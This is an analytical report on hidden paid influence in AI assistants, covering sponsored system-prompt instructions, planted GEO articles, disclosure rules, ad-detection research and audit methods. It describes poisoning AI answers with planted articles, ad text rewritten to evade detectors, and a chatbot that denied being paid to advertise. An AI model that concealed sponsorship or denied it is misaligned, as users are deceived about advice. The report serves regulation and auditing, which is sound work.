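The model fits planted articles better than an operator that takes money from a sponsor. A web search can return both honest and paid pages, just as the shopper in the model might see either kind of message. If an operator adds a sponsor to its system prompt, the instruction can affect every answer about that kind of product, and the user sees no honest messages to offset it unless they ask somewhere else.

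### Will users leave?

People could respond to paid influence on AI assistants by leaving or by growing used to it, or those who mind could move to ad-free products while everyone else stays. The kind of evidence differs for each response, and some of it concerns labelled ads rather than hidden payment.

The best argument that users would leave an assistant over hidden payments starts from the tabloid experiment, in which the outlet lost credibility when readers learned about the payment. An assistant is itself the outlet, and it is also the product its company sells. A user who asked about an illness or a debt may feel more betrayed than a reader of a fashion blog, and can ask a competitor the same question within a minute. Perplexity considered the risk serious enough to give up ad revenue.

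But readers who trust a source less don't necessarily stop using it. Colliander and Erlandsson measured attitudes and purchase intentions, not whether people stopped reading, and the blog surveys show that people will read things they don't much trust. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had kept their book still kept it after they learned how the chatbot had steered them. They weren't deciding whether to use the chatbot again, though, and keeping a cheap novel is a weak test of loyalty.

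Suspicion has not obviously driven people away from ChatGPT either. In January 2026, before ChatGPT carried any ads, many of its users already believed it contained paid placements. Similarly, most readers of the branded version of the pie recipe suspected a sponsor and remained about as interested as everyone else.

### Will they get used to it?

Gerrath and Usrey provide the most direct evidence that people adapt to paid reviews. They asked 567 readers of product review blogs to name the blog they visited most and imagine that it had just announced a sponsorship deal. Readers who thought paid reviews were already common on the blog were more willing to return, and the blogger's reasons for accepting the money mattered less to them. The researchers draw on an older theory that an unfamiliar message makes people uncertain and even hostile, and that this reaction fades with repetition.

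The researchers didn't control how common paid reviews were on each blog. Readers who disliked paid reviews may have already left the blogs that ran many of them, so that only tolerant readers remained to answer the questions. That would produce the same pattern even if no one had got used to paid reviews.

In a further experiment with 832 people, readers of lifestyle blogs, where writers share personal experiences, still cared why the blogger had taken the money, however common they thought sponsorship was. An AI assistant can resemble either a lifestyle blog or a review site. Someone using it to compare vacuum cleaners may come to accept a commercial motive, as people do on review sites, but someone talking to it about a divorce may not.

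OpenAI has said that its measures of trust did not fall after it introduced ads in ChatGPT. This is some evidence that users accept labelled ads below an answer, and it is consistent with the rapid growth of its ad business to 89 countries. But advertising revenue is a poor measure of users' behaviour, because it can rise when a company shows ads in more places and to more people, even if some users leave or use the product less.

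The statement is also weak evidence about hidden payment. Users who can see that an ad is separate from the answer have no particular reason to trust the answer less. If OpenAI were selling influence over the answers and nobody knew, its trust measures would look the same.

### Will those who mind go elsewhere?

The market could split because people differ in how much they object to paid influence. In Liljander and colleagues' experiment, 41% thought a blogger need not reveal a company's support, and the rest disagreed. Anthropic advertises Claude as free of ads, and ChatGPT's free users could avoid ads by accepting fewer messages. People who strongly object can therefore avoid ads without giving up AI assistants, and a company can make money by serving these people.

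Such a split would also distort surveys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of an assistant's 100 users trust it and 40 don't. If 20 of the distrustful users leave, 60 of the remaining 80 trust it, and the company can report that trust has risen from 60% to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind. To detect this, a survey would have to follow the same people over time, including those who left.

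What people say about ads is weak evidence that they will leave a product because of them. In the Ipsos survey, 52% said that positive comments online made them more likely to buy a product, but that figure doesn't show how many bought one. Answers to "Would you stop using an assistant that carried ads?" have the same weakness. Cancelled subscriptions, opt-outs and use of competing products would be much better evidence, if compared with what the same people did before the ads.

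People who switch assistants to avoid ads may also still get paid recommendations, but without labels. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because of a labelled ad for running shoes could get an unlabelled paid recommendation from an ad-free competitor that had retrieved a planted article.

Of the three outcomes, adaptation seems the most likely for labelled ads, with a minority of users moving elsewhere. A mass departure would probably require proof that a company had secretly sold a major assistant's recommendations, and no such case exists.

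### What differs from the blogs

A few large operators dominate the market for AI assistants. Unlike a paid blogger, a large operator would bear most of the loss of trust caused by its secret deals, which gives it a reason to refuse them. But if all the large operators accepted hidden payments, dissatisfied users would have fewer alternatives than blog readers had.

An operator's reputation is also worth more than a blogger's. Colleen Caldwell risked a part-time income for $12, while a company with a popular assistant would risk the business that everything else it sells depends on. The tabloid experiment suggests that the sponsor would be harmed less than the operator. A sponsor may therefore be willing to offer a secret deal that a careful operator should turn down.

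The privacy of the answers weakens this restraint, because a hidden payment is less likely to be exposed when each answer appears on one person's screen. Employees of a big company could still expose a scheme, so privacy probably protects small operators and tool providers more than the companies behind the best-known assistants.

When an article is planted, the writer and the sponsor share the gain, while the operator, which received nothing, may lose its users' trust if they discover that its answers repeat paid praise. That risk gives even an honest operator a commercial reason to look for planted articles, but only to the extent that users would otherwise find out.

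## Disclosure rules and how well they are followed

An operator that expects nobody to discover a hidden payment has little commercial reason to disclose it, but may have a legal one. In the United States, the main law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The ban applies in any medium, so the FTC could act against hidden payments to bloggers without a new law. Its guidance explains who must disclose a payment, and how.

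### The 2006 letter

In 2005 Commercial Alert, which had earlier complained about search engines, petitioned the FTC about companies that paid people to promote their products. FTC staff replied on 7 December 2006 that consumers may give such praise more weight because of the speaker's "assumed independence from the marketer" (quoted in ClickZ's *FTC Response to WOM Issue Won't Change Much*). *Failure to Disclose Payment for Word-of-Mouth Marketing Can Violate FTC Act* (Zale, 2006) summarises the staff's conclusion that a marketer who paid for praise could break the law if the relationship was neither disclosed nor clear from the context.

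The staff declined to write guidelines and said they would consider cases one by one, so people could read the letter in opposite ways. Next TV's *FTC* reported that hidden payment was not deceptive "on its face". But Mary Engle, who oversaw advertising practices at the agency, said "if you're being paid, you should disclose that" in a newspaper report copied in Infowarrior's *FTC Moves to Unmask Word-of-Mouth Marketing*. She also said the agency had not yet brought a case against a word-of-mouth marketer.

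Ingram (2006) called the staff's opinion "the PayPerPost rule", and PayPerPost soon required disclosure. But bloggers still had to guess what counted as disclosure. A lawyer writing for Stanford CIS (2006), a centre for internet law, thought a notice in a site's terms of service was not enough, because hardly anyone except lawyers reads those terms.

### The guides of 2009, 2015 and 2023

In October 2009 the FTC revised its endorsement guides for the first time since 1980. If a blogger received cash or free products for a review, the post now counted as an endorsement, and the blogger had to disclose any connection with the seller that readers would not expect. Both the blogger and the advertiser could be liable for a missing disclosure. The guides are not binding law, so the FTC still has to prove in each case that the conduct was deceptive.

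Asked at a conference that autumn what an advertiser should do about a paid blogger who doesn't disclose, Engle said the company should have a policy requiring disclosure and "fire" bloggers who ignored it. The audience laughed when she added that the FTC wouldn't sue "right away", according to FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Issues and Then Explains New Guidance* (2009). The National Law Review advised companies to check their reviewers' blogs as well. It is sensible to give advertisers this job, since they know whom they have paid and the FTC usually doesn't.

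In December 2015 the FTC issued a policy statement on ads that look like the articles around them. Such an ad is deceptive if its format makes people think it comes from an independent source, even if every claim in it is true. Readers must be able to recognise it as advertising, and agencies that help create it can be liable along with the advertiser. In a guide published with the statement, the FTC asked advertisers to keep the disclosure attached when others republish the ad, for example in unpaid search results. An AI assistant that repeats a sponsored article without its label raises the same problem.

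The 2023 version of the endorsement guides has the strictest definition of a clear disclosure. The disclosure must be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and online it should be "unavoidable". Intermediaries such as advertising agencies and review brokers can now be liable too, and a marketplace like PayPerPost would probably count as one. In its published answers to common questions, the FTC also rejects a single notice on a blog's home page because people may read a review without seeing it, so Colleen Caldwell's blue button would not be enough.

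### How many people disclose

*Endorsements on Social Media* (Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty, 2018) searched more than 500,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest posts for affiliate links, which can earn the poster a commission and are recognizable by their web addresses. Only about 10% of the videos and posts with such links had any disclosure. The study checked written descriptions, so the rate for YouTube would be somewhat higher if some creators disclosed the links only aloud. In a separate test with 1,791 people, short notices that didn't explain the arrangement often failed to make it clear.

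Ershov, He and Seiler estimated that 96% of paid influencer posts on Twitter were undisclosed. Their study, *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, drew on more than 100 million posts about a large set of brands. They used a statistical method to infer which posts were paid, because a paid tweet need not contain any link or code that shows it was paid for.

Even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million tweets include 400 disclosed ads and no hidden ones. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining tweets would find about 10,000 "undisclosed ads", and the apparent rate of concealment would be 96%. The result therefore depends on how well the researchers could tell a paid influencer from an enthusiastic customer. False alarms matter less for their finding that the undisclosed share fell only slightly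 over time despite stronger enforcement, provided the method's errors stayed about the same.

The European Commission published the results of a third kind of check in February 2024. Consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland reviewed the posts of 576 influencers. Nearly all (97%) published commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The 20% is a share of influencers rather than ads, so an influencer who labelled nine ads out of ten would not count towards it. The authorities chose whom to check and may have picked influencers they already suspected.

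The three rates measure different things, but all are low, even though they come from years when the rules were much clearer than in 2006. They are probably too pessimistic as a forecast for a company like OpenAI, which has lawyers, a reputation to protect and a regulator watching it. They are a better forecast for the small businesses behind agents' tools, among which Pouryousef and colleagues found similarly few labels.

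### Who would owe the disclosure in an AI answer

The law is clearest for a labelled ad below an AI answer. The operator is responsible for making the label noticeable, and the advertiser can be liable for what the ad claims. Disputes are likely to be about the label's size and wording, as they were with search engines.

If an airline pays an operator to add a line to the system prompt, both would probably have to disclose the payment, as a paid blogger and an advertiser do. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, paid $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it sold higher positions in rankings it presented as objective. An assistant that recommends loans for a hidden fee would be doing much the same thing.

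Whether the endorsement guides apply to an assistant is less certain. They concern messages that seem to reflect the views of someone other than the advertiser, and a language model may not have views. But the 2023 guides also cover an endorser that only appears to be a person or an institution, and the general ban on deception applies whether or not the guides do. Responsibility is harder to assign when a travel site builds its assistant on another company's model. The duty to disclose is presumably the site's, because the site wrote the instruction and took the money, and the model's developer may never have seen the instruction.

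The sponsor and the writer of a planted article must disclose the payment to readers on the page. A company can break Section 5 without intending to deceive anyone, so ignorance is not a complete defence for the operator of an assistant that cites the page. But the operator has no payment of its own to disclose. Its position would be weaker if the article carried a "sponsored" label and the assistant presented the claims as independent advice, because the operator would have had the information and its product would have removed it.

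When an AI model uses a tool, a server operator who earns a commission must disclose it, but only the company that runs the app can show the disclosure to the user. The server may mark a result "[Sponsored]", but the model may drop the marker before the user sees it. A marker that only software reads is hardly "difficult to miss" for an ordinary consumer. The guides don't settle whether the operator or the app company is at fault if the marker disappears.

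### The FTC's proposal on altered answers

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which covers AI companies that change their systems' answers for undisclosed reasons. It invited comments until the end of the month. The agency argues that because companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems, users expect a system to pursue what they ask for. A company may therefore be deceiving users if it deliberately steers answers towards something else without making this clear, but not if the technology's limits cause mistakes.

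A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that a company could change users' expectations with a clear and persistent notice, but the FTC gives little guidance on what it should contain.

The proposal is mainly about politics. President Trump ordered the FTC to write it in December 2025 as part of a campaign against state regulation of AI. The agency argues that federal law overrides Colorado's AI act where the two conflict. In the FTC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends." PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) singles out the example of a developer secretly training a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts.

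The reasoning nevertheless applies to paid recommendations. The FTC treats a company's motive as irrelevant, "whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". A traveller who asks for the best flight and gets the sponsor's flight instead has been steered towards someone else's goal.

Most of the objections to the proposal are also weaker when the hidden objective is a sponsor's. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that commented jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal, partly because it would make the agency judge which answers are accurate enough. To enforce a rule on hidden payments, the agency would need to find out whether money changed hands and affected the answer, but it would not need to judge the answer's merits. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the First Amendment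 protects most of what AI systems tell users, but they accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest "may, of course, be deceptive", as it would be in a search engine.

One criticism that carries over is the objection by Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, that the FTC infers a promise from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which reasonable people don't take literally. The FTC also cites a figure that users accept over 90% of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on the answers, but doesn't show what they expect the system to be designed for. He wants surveys or similar evidence for each company.

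The same gap could weaken a case about payment, because the duty to disclose covers connections that consumers would not expect. An operator might argue that users who already suspected paid placements were not misled, but this would be a poor defence because those users still wouldn't know which answer a sponsor had paid for. OpenAI could hardly use it, because if its promise about ads and answers were false, the FTC could rely on that broken promise without having to infer a promise from a slogan.

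### A bill on paid influence

On 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its advertising plans, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of several AI companies. Quiver Quantitative's *Markey Questions AI Companies on Advertising Plans in Chatbots* (2026) reports his concern about "blurred advertising" that resembles a genuine response. In August, Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

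The bill would apply to operators whose consumer tools have more than 50,000 monthly users. They would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement leads an answer to mention a product, rank it or leave out a rival, even if the user never asked for a recommendation. The notice would have to appear with or before the content, be visible without scrolling and stay attached when someone saves or shares the conversation. Any affiliate link would also need a notice. Operators would also have to keep an internal register of the arrangements that influence their answers, which investigators could request.

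An injured user could sue for their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the award if the operator acted knowingly. A secret line in a system prompt can affect a million answers. If each led to a successful $1,000 claim, the operator would owe a billion dollars, so even a small chance of discovery would be a serious threat.

The bill is less clear about planted articles. An operator must disclose when an answer draws on a retrieved source that "a third party" funded under a commercial arrangement, and the definition of such an arrangement doesn't require the operator to be part of it. Read literally, this would make Baidu or Google responsible for labelling articles that a GEO vendor had secretly placed, although they couldn't register an arrangement they didn't know about. Elsewhere, the bill defines "sponsored content" as the result of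 a deal between the operator and a third party, which suggests that it is mainly aimed at such deals.

The bill would also let users ask whether a commercial arrangement affected any answer in the conversation, and forbid operators from instructing a model to deny one. In the chatbot experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues, a participant received a reply from the model denying that it was being paid to advertise. A ban on such instructions wouldn't cover a false answer that the model generated without being told to, so operators would have to base the reply on their records instead of leaving it to the model.

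*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), from Rep. Seth Magaziner's office, supports the bill by citing a study in which "almost all" models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. The study is probably the experiment by Wu and colleagues. That experiment is a reason to regulate instructions that favour sponsors, but it doesn't show that any company uses them.

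### Europe and China

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each ad clearly, name the company behind it and whoever paid for it, and explain the main reasons a particular user is seeing it. Platforms must also let users declare that their own posts are commercial. It is debatable whether Article 26 covers ads in a chatbot, because the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and distributes it to the public, while a chatbot writes a private reply.

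An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, may be more useful. It bans paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear, and search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking. A court might have to decide whether an assistant's answer is a search result, but the directive also has a general ban on hiding a commercial purpose, whatever the format.

The EU's AI Act adds little to the rules on disclosing paid recommendations. It requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark certain AI-generated content. A traveller could receive both notices and still not know that a hotel had paid for the recommendation. The act also prohibits some manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and paying too much for a room is unlikely to meet that threshold.

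China's advertising law requires ads to be recognisable as ads. Rules from 2023 apply this to the internet and require an "advertisement" label on paid search rankings, and on reviews or personal stories that promote a product and include a way to buy it. A listicle with a shopping link clearly needs the label. A listicle that praises the client but has no way to buy the product falls under the general requirement, and an investigator would first have to show that somebody paid for it.

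China's internet regulator issued a bulletin against malicious GEO marketing in August, after the state broadcaster's test in March, but acting against thousands of individual accounts would be slow. Baidu is an easier target because it runs both a publishing platform that the network uses and the assistant that cited the network's articles most.

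## Audit methods that carry over from paid blogging

All these rules depend on somebody proving that someone was paid. In 2006 an outsider could find good evidence in an afternoon, because PayPerPost showed its offers to anyone who registered and the sponsored posts were public. AI answers are private, but outsiders can still investigate parts of the business around them in the same way.

### Joining the market

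Toni Schneider signed up to PayPerPost in October 2006 and picked an offer more or less at random. It paid $10 and barred any mention of the marketplace. The advertiser, a site called WeddingStrategies, wanted a post of at least 300 words with "wedding" or "weddings" in the title, on a non-business blog with a PageRank of 3. Schneider then searched Technorati, a search engine for blogs, for "WeddingStrategies". Several bloggers had written about the site in the previous couple of days, and none of them disclosed a payment.

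The offer is better evidence than anything in the posts because it came from the advertiser and stated the price and terms. A bride who liked a wedding site could have written a favorable post about it without being paid. The offer showed Schneider that the site was buying posts that week and preferred bloggers not to mention the marketplace.

Coincidence is an unlikely explanation for the posts Schneider found, but the offer doesn't prove that WeddingStrategies paid for each one. If bloggers independently published an average of one unpaid mention of the site a month (an invented figure), the chance of three or more in two days would be about 1 in 20,000. But a competition or a news story could have prompted several posts at once. To be certain about a particular post, he would have needed the blogger's admission or PayPerPost's payment records.

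The closest equivalent today is the trade in GEO. China Media Project reports that Chinese vendors sell it openly on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, where a three-month subscription costs between $520 and $4,765. One provider told the state broadcaster that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, a hidden camera filmed the man behind the software used in the broadcaster's test saying, "We in the GEO industry are basically poisoning [AI]."

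Someone who buys from such a vendor can prove that it publishes articles for money and can identify some of the accounts it uses, as Tang and colleagues did with their two orders. The vendor's guarantee is unproven until someone tests it. A customer also learns less than Schneider did, because PayPerPost showed every registered blogger what many advertisers wanted, while a GEO customer normally sees only their own order. An investigator who got a job writing for a vendor would see instructions from many clients, but this would take longer and involve more deception.

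Buying articles can also do harm. The broadcaster's invented wristband was said to test blood sugar, and someone with diabetes might have taken the AI recommendations seriously. An investigator can reduce the risk by inventing a harmless product, such as a brand of coat hanger, and having the articles removed afterwards.

Affiliate programmes are easier to enter because they recruit website owners and have to tell them what commission they will earn. An auditor could also register a test server with a company that sells advertising for AI agents, then see which sponsors' ads arrive and whether the ads are labelled.

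Signing up as an advertiser with one of the big assistants shows only what the operator sells openly. Anyone who opens an advertiser's account with OpenAI can confirm that it offers ad cards below the answer, but a secret deal to change the answer itself would not be listed there. An investigator could pose as a hotel chain and ask for such a deal, but a refusal might only mean that the operator found the offer too small or the investigator suspicious.

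### Following names, links and codes

Schneider's second step needed only the advertiser's name, and it works best when that name is obscure. Few people would write about WeddingStrategies without a reason, whereas a search for Hewlett-Packard in 2006 would have returned thousands of posts by ordinary printer owners.

An auditor can apply this method to the pages an AI answer cites. If a shopper's question about liver tablets leads to an unfamiliar brand, the auditor can search for the brand's name and see who else has praised it. Schneider could use Technorati to find public blog posts, but nobody outside OpenAI can search the answers ChatGPT has given to other people. The auditor has to ask the questions again, and the new answers may differ from the ones other people received.

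Affiliate links provide more specific evidence because each one carries a code that identifies who earns the commission. If five review sites that look independent use the same code, the same account collects the commission from all five. The code still links the sites if their writing style changes, and the owner can't remove it without giving up the commission.

The affiliate code doesn't prove that the shop has paid anyone, and Pouryousef and colleagues didn't treat it as proof of who had placed an ad. They could be more certain about tools that people install on their own computers, because they could read the program. They found the operator's affiliate identifier in 48 of 52 packages that served ads, and in 27 packages the program itself added the paid element.

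Redirects make links harder to trace. Some links contain the final address in encoded form, which an auditor can decode without visiting the site. Opening the others may cost an advertiser money, but asking the advertiser's permission first would reveal the audit.

These methods can show that someone had a financial interest in a page or tool behind the answer, but not that this interest changed the answer. If the sponsor pays the operator, auditors may have nothing to trace. A hotel can pay a flat fee for a line in the system prompt that gets the assistant to name it. This requires no article, link or code, and the evidence is in the two companies' accounts. A commission deal is more likely to be exposed, because the hotel must learn which guests came from the assistant. If it does this through a code in the assistant's booking link, anyone who receives the link can read the code. The companies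 could also match bookings privately, so a link without a code doesn't prove that the recommendation is independent.

### Reading the text

Schneider thought the WeddingStrategies posts sounded artificial, more like infomercials than blog posts. Researchers have trained software to judge AI answers in a similar way. The software needs only the text, so it could in principle work even when an auditor can find no link or offer.

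In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) used an existing dataset of 30,731 answers from four AI search products, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Language models had worked real ads, collected for related searches, into 13,996 of the answers. Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on most of the data and kept some for testing. They then had models rewrite the test ads in new styles, as an advertiser trying to avoid detection might.

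The new ads were either overt or covert, and appealed either to reason or to emotion. A covert, rational ad might mention a product as one option among several and give its battery life. The researchers also used newer models to write the ads. They kept everything else the same, including the product and the answer around it, so any drop in detection came from the way the ad was written.

| Detector | Ads found, familiar style and models | Ads found, hardest new test |
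|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each word | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| BERT, labels each word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, judges single sentences | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector missed 3 of 1,904 ads in the familiar test and only 22 in the hardest one. The random forest, which is light enough to run on a phone, went from missing about one ad in eleven to missing more than half. It checks only which words a sentence contains, while the best detector processes each word in the context of the whole answer. An auditor with a powerful enough computer could use the best detector, but a person who wants an ad blocker on a cheap phone might not be able to.

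Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26. Emotional ads were usually easier to detect than rational ones, perhaps because a model needs extra words to create a mood. This is a problem for consumers because rational ads, which soberly list true advantages, are also likely to persuade them.

Even the best detector would raise many false alarms if hidden ads were rare. In the test, 31% of the answers contained an ad. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 99.5%, which implies about ten false alarms among the 4,316 answers without ads. If only one answer in a thousand contained an ad, a million answers would include 1,000 with ads. The detector would find about 990 of those but also flag roughly 2,200 answers without ads, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct. An auditor could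 use it to choose which answers to investigate, but would need other evidence to make an accusation.

Other results are less encouraging. In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) first trained a detector on an older collection of ads. It was about 98% accurate on similar material but caught only about a third of ads that another program wrote in different ways. After training on more varied examples, the best detector caught around 90%. When the researchers used a detector's judgements to improve the ad-writing program, even strong detectors missed about half of its ads.

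Kim and colleagues also entered a competition run by Touché, a series of research workshops on software that analyses arguments. Their detector found 48% of the ads in the 2025 test, and 95% of what it flagged was correct. The winning entry found 76% of the ads, and 79% of what it flagged was correct. An entry based on the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 found almost none, so asking a chatbot whether an answer contains an ad may not be much use.

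These scores are far below ModernBERT's, but Kim and colleagues faced a harder test. Heineking and colleagues trained their detectors on the same newer collection that supplied the test ads, while Kim and colleagues had only the older collection and examples they made themselves. An auditor examining a real assistant would be closer to Kim and colleagues' situation, because nobody has a collection of confirmed secret ads from that assistant to train on.

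Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* describes that year's competition, in which teams also mark the exact location of each ad and remove it. In its example, someone asks for a cheap cold-brew coffee maker. The answer lists three, then adds a question about cold brew on the go and praise for a tea company's bottle. Software can delete the passage about the bottle and leave a useful answer. If payment had decided which three coffee makers appeared, deleting a sentence wouldn't bring back the one the sponsor had displaced.

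In the dataset that Heineking and colleagues used, a model added each ad after another system had finished the answer. They plan to test answers that favour an advertiser from the first word, because a detector may depend on noticing where the inserted text begins. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce such answers by changing word probabilities while the model writes, which may leave a less detectable boundary between the ad and the rest of the answer.

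The examples labelled as free of ads may also be mislabelled, because they came from commercial products and the dataset's creators could not inspect those companies' contracts. If one of the products had secretly favoured a sponsor, the detectors would have learned to treat its paid recommendations as ad-free.

Even a perfect detector of promotional writing would not detect payment. A model can praise a vacuum cleaner because its sources do, even if no one has paid, and a sponsor can pay for an answer that merely leaves out a rival. The bloggers who wrote about WeddingStrategies sounded like salesmen, but only the $10 offer showed that someone was paying them.

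### Monitoring by order

Regulators can avoid much of this guesswork by making the company that pays for endorsements check them, since it already knows whom it pays. The FTC did this in 2011 with Legacy Learning Systems, which sold guitar lessons on DVD. According to the FTC, Legacy paid commissions to people who posed as ordinary customers or independent reviewers and recommended its courses in articles and blog posts. These endorsements brought in more than $5 million in sales. Legacy settled for $250,000 without admitting it had broken the law.

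The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2011) requires Legacy to identify the 50 affiliates who bring in the most revenue and check their websites at least once a month, and also to check a random 50 of the others. Legacy must make these visits unannounced and try to hide who is making them. If it reasonably concludes that an affiliate has failed to disclose the commission clearly, it must immediately expel and stop paying that affiliate. Every affiliate must sign a statement agreeing to the order, and Legacy must keep reports of its checks. These duties last until at least June 2031.

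The top 50 probably account for much of the money, while the random sample means a small affiliate can't count on being ignored. If Legacy had 1,000 smaller affiliates, each would have a 5% chance of a visit in any month and a 46% chance over a year. If 5% of them were hiding their commissions, a single month's sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one offender.

A member of the public objected that the FTC would spend too much reading the monthly reports. The FTC (2011) replied that the reports were necessary and would not take excessive resources. That seems right for a hundred websites a month. A more serious weakness is that Legacy had earned millions from these affiliates, which gave it a reason not to check them closely. The threat of a penalty, then up to $16,000 for each violation of a final order, gave it a reason to do so anyway.

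Later settlements used the same approach. Machinima, an online entertainment network, had paid people to praise Microsoft's Xbox One on YouTube without adequate disclosure. The FTC ordered it to monitor its video makers and forbade it to pay those who didn't disclose. The department store Lord & Taylor had given 50 fashion influencers a dress and, according to the FTC, "thousands of dollars" for posting pictures of themselves in it. Cooley's *Enforcement Against Lord & Taylor Proves FTC Serious About Native Advertising Guidelines* (2016) explains that the store must review influencers' posts and drop anyone who leaves out the disclosure.

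A hotel chain that pays an assistant's operator for recommendations is in Legacy's position. An order like Legacy's could require the chain to question the assistant every month from ordinary accounts and to stop paying the operator if the answers didn't disclose the deal. These checks would be cheap, but the chain couldn't see the system prompt or check what the operator did for other sponsors.

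A duty on the operator could go further by requiring it to keep a complete list of the companies that pay it and the tools that earn it commissions, much like the register in Magaziner's bill. Each month, staff who don't work on advertising would question the live product from accounts that nobody could recognise as tests. Some questions would concern the most lucrative sponsors, and a random selection would cover the rest. If an answer favoured a sponsor without disclosure, the operator would have to end the paid arrangement.

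Because an assistant's answers vary, the operator would also have to save more than Legacy did for each test: the full answer, the system prompt, the retrieved pages, the tool outputs and the model version. If the operator used test accounts, it would not have to give a regulator its users' private conversations.

A monthly audit of 50 questions would probably be too small. If one answer in a thousand contained an undisclosed paid placement, a random sample of 50 would miss the practice 95% of the time. The operator would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one placement. That is a trivial number for an AI company, and it doesn't grow with the number of users. But staff could recognise the placement only by comparing the answers with the list of sponsors.

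The operator might leave a secret deal off that list. Legacy had to monitor other people, but an AI operator would be monitoring itself, so the order would need an independent auditor with access to the operator's accounts, contracts and system prompts. The FTC would also need grounds to impose such an order, which usually means someone outside the company has to discover a first offence. Monitoring can then stop the company from repeating it.

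### What each method can reach

| Method | Use on blogs | Reach in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the market | Revealed a $10 offer behind several undisclosed posts | GEO vendors, affiliate programmes and ad networks for tools, but not a private deal with an operator |
| Searching for a name | Found other posts about the same advertiser | Cited pages and the accounts that published them, but not other users' answers |
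| Following links and codes | Helped Google find sites that sold links | Who would earn from a cited page or tool, but not a flat fee paid to an operator |
| Reading the text | Raised suspicion when posts sounded like infomercials | Ads inserted into finished answers; untested on answers that favour a sponsor throughout |
| Monitoring by order | Made Legacy check its affiliates' sites every month | An operator's own deals, if an independent auditor can see its accounts and system prompts |

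## Testing answers when the payment leaves no public trace

A flat fee from a sponsor to an assistant's operator is the hardest arrangement to expose. Suppose a hotel chain, Alder, pays an operator $2 million a year for recommendations, and the operator adds a sentence to the assistant's system prompt. This leaves no link or code to follow. A traveller who is recommended Alder can't tell whether the money made a difference, because the assistant might have suggested Alder anyway.

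If Alder's payment is working, though, the assistant recommends Alder more often than it otherwise would. An outsider who collects enough answers can look for that increase with a paired test.

### Setting up a paired test

Before seeing any answers, the auditor writes down the suspected sponsor and a set of questions. The questions should resemble what customers ask. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, took Italian search terms that name no brand and had a language model turn each one into a question, such as which motorbike insurance to choose.

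Naming the suspect in advance matters because brands rise and fall by chance. Someone who compares 1,000 brands at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had the same trouble when they scanned answers for hidden agendas of any kind. One of their examples of commercial manipulation may be a false alarm. A small DeepSeek model, asked to compare two makes of car, wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", but nothing suggests that a rival paid for the insult.

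The auditor then needs two conditions that differ in the payment and in as little else as possible. One option is to compare answers before and after a deal. A secret deal has no announced date, but a company's first labelled ad on ChatGPT, or a public partnership, gives a date when favouritism might have begun. The auditor must already have the earlier answers, because nobody can go back and query a past version of ChatGPT. A research group would therefore have to record answers to a fixed list of questions every week, before it knew which companies would matter.

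An auditor can also put the same questions to an assistant's ad-supported and ad-free tiers on the same day, or track a rival that resembles the sponsor in price, size and fame but has no known deal. If Alder's rate rises from 50% to 60% while its rival's rises from 48% to 55%, something other than the deal probably explains most of Alder's gain, leaving 3 points to investigate.

An auditor can also create a comparison by changing the user's message. In *Just Ask for a Table*, telling models to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. The researchers meant this request to protect users, but an auditor could ask each question with and without it and see which brands are recommended less often. The request might push a model towards obscure brands for reasons unrelated to money, so the auditor should also try it on the same model without the operator's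 system prompt, if the model's maker sells direct access. This test probably wouldn't reveal a preference that came from training.

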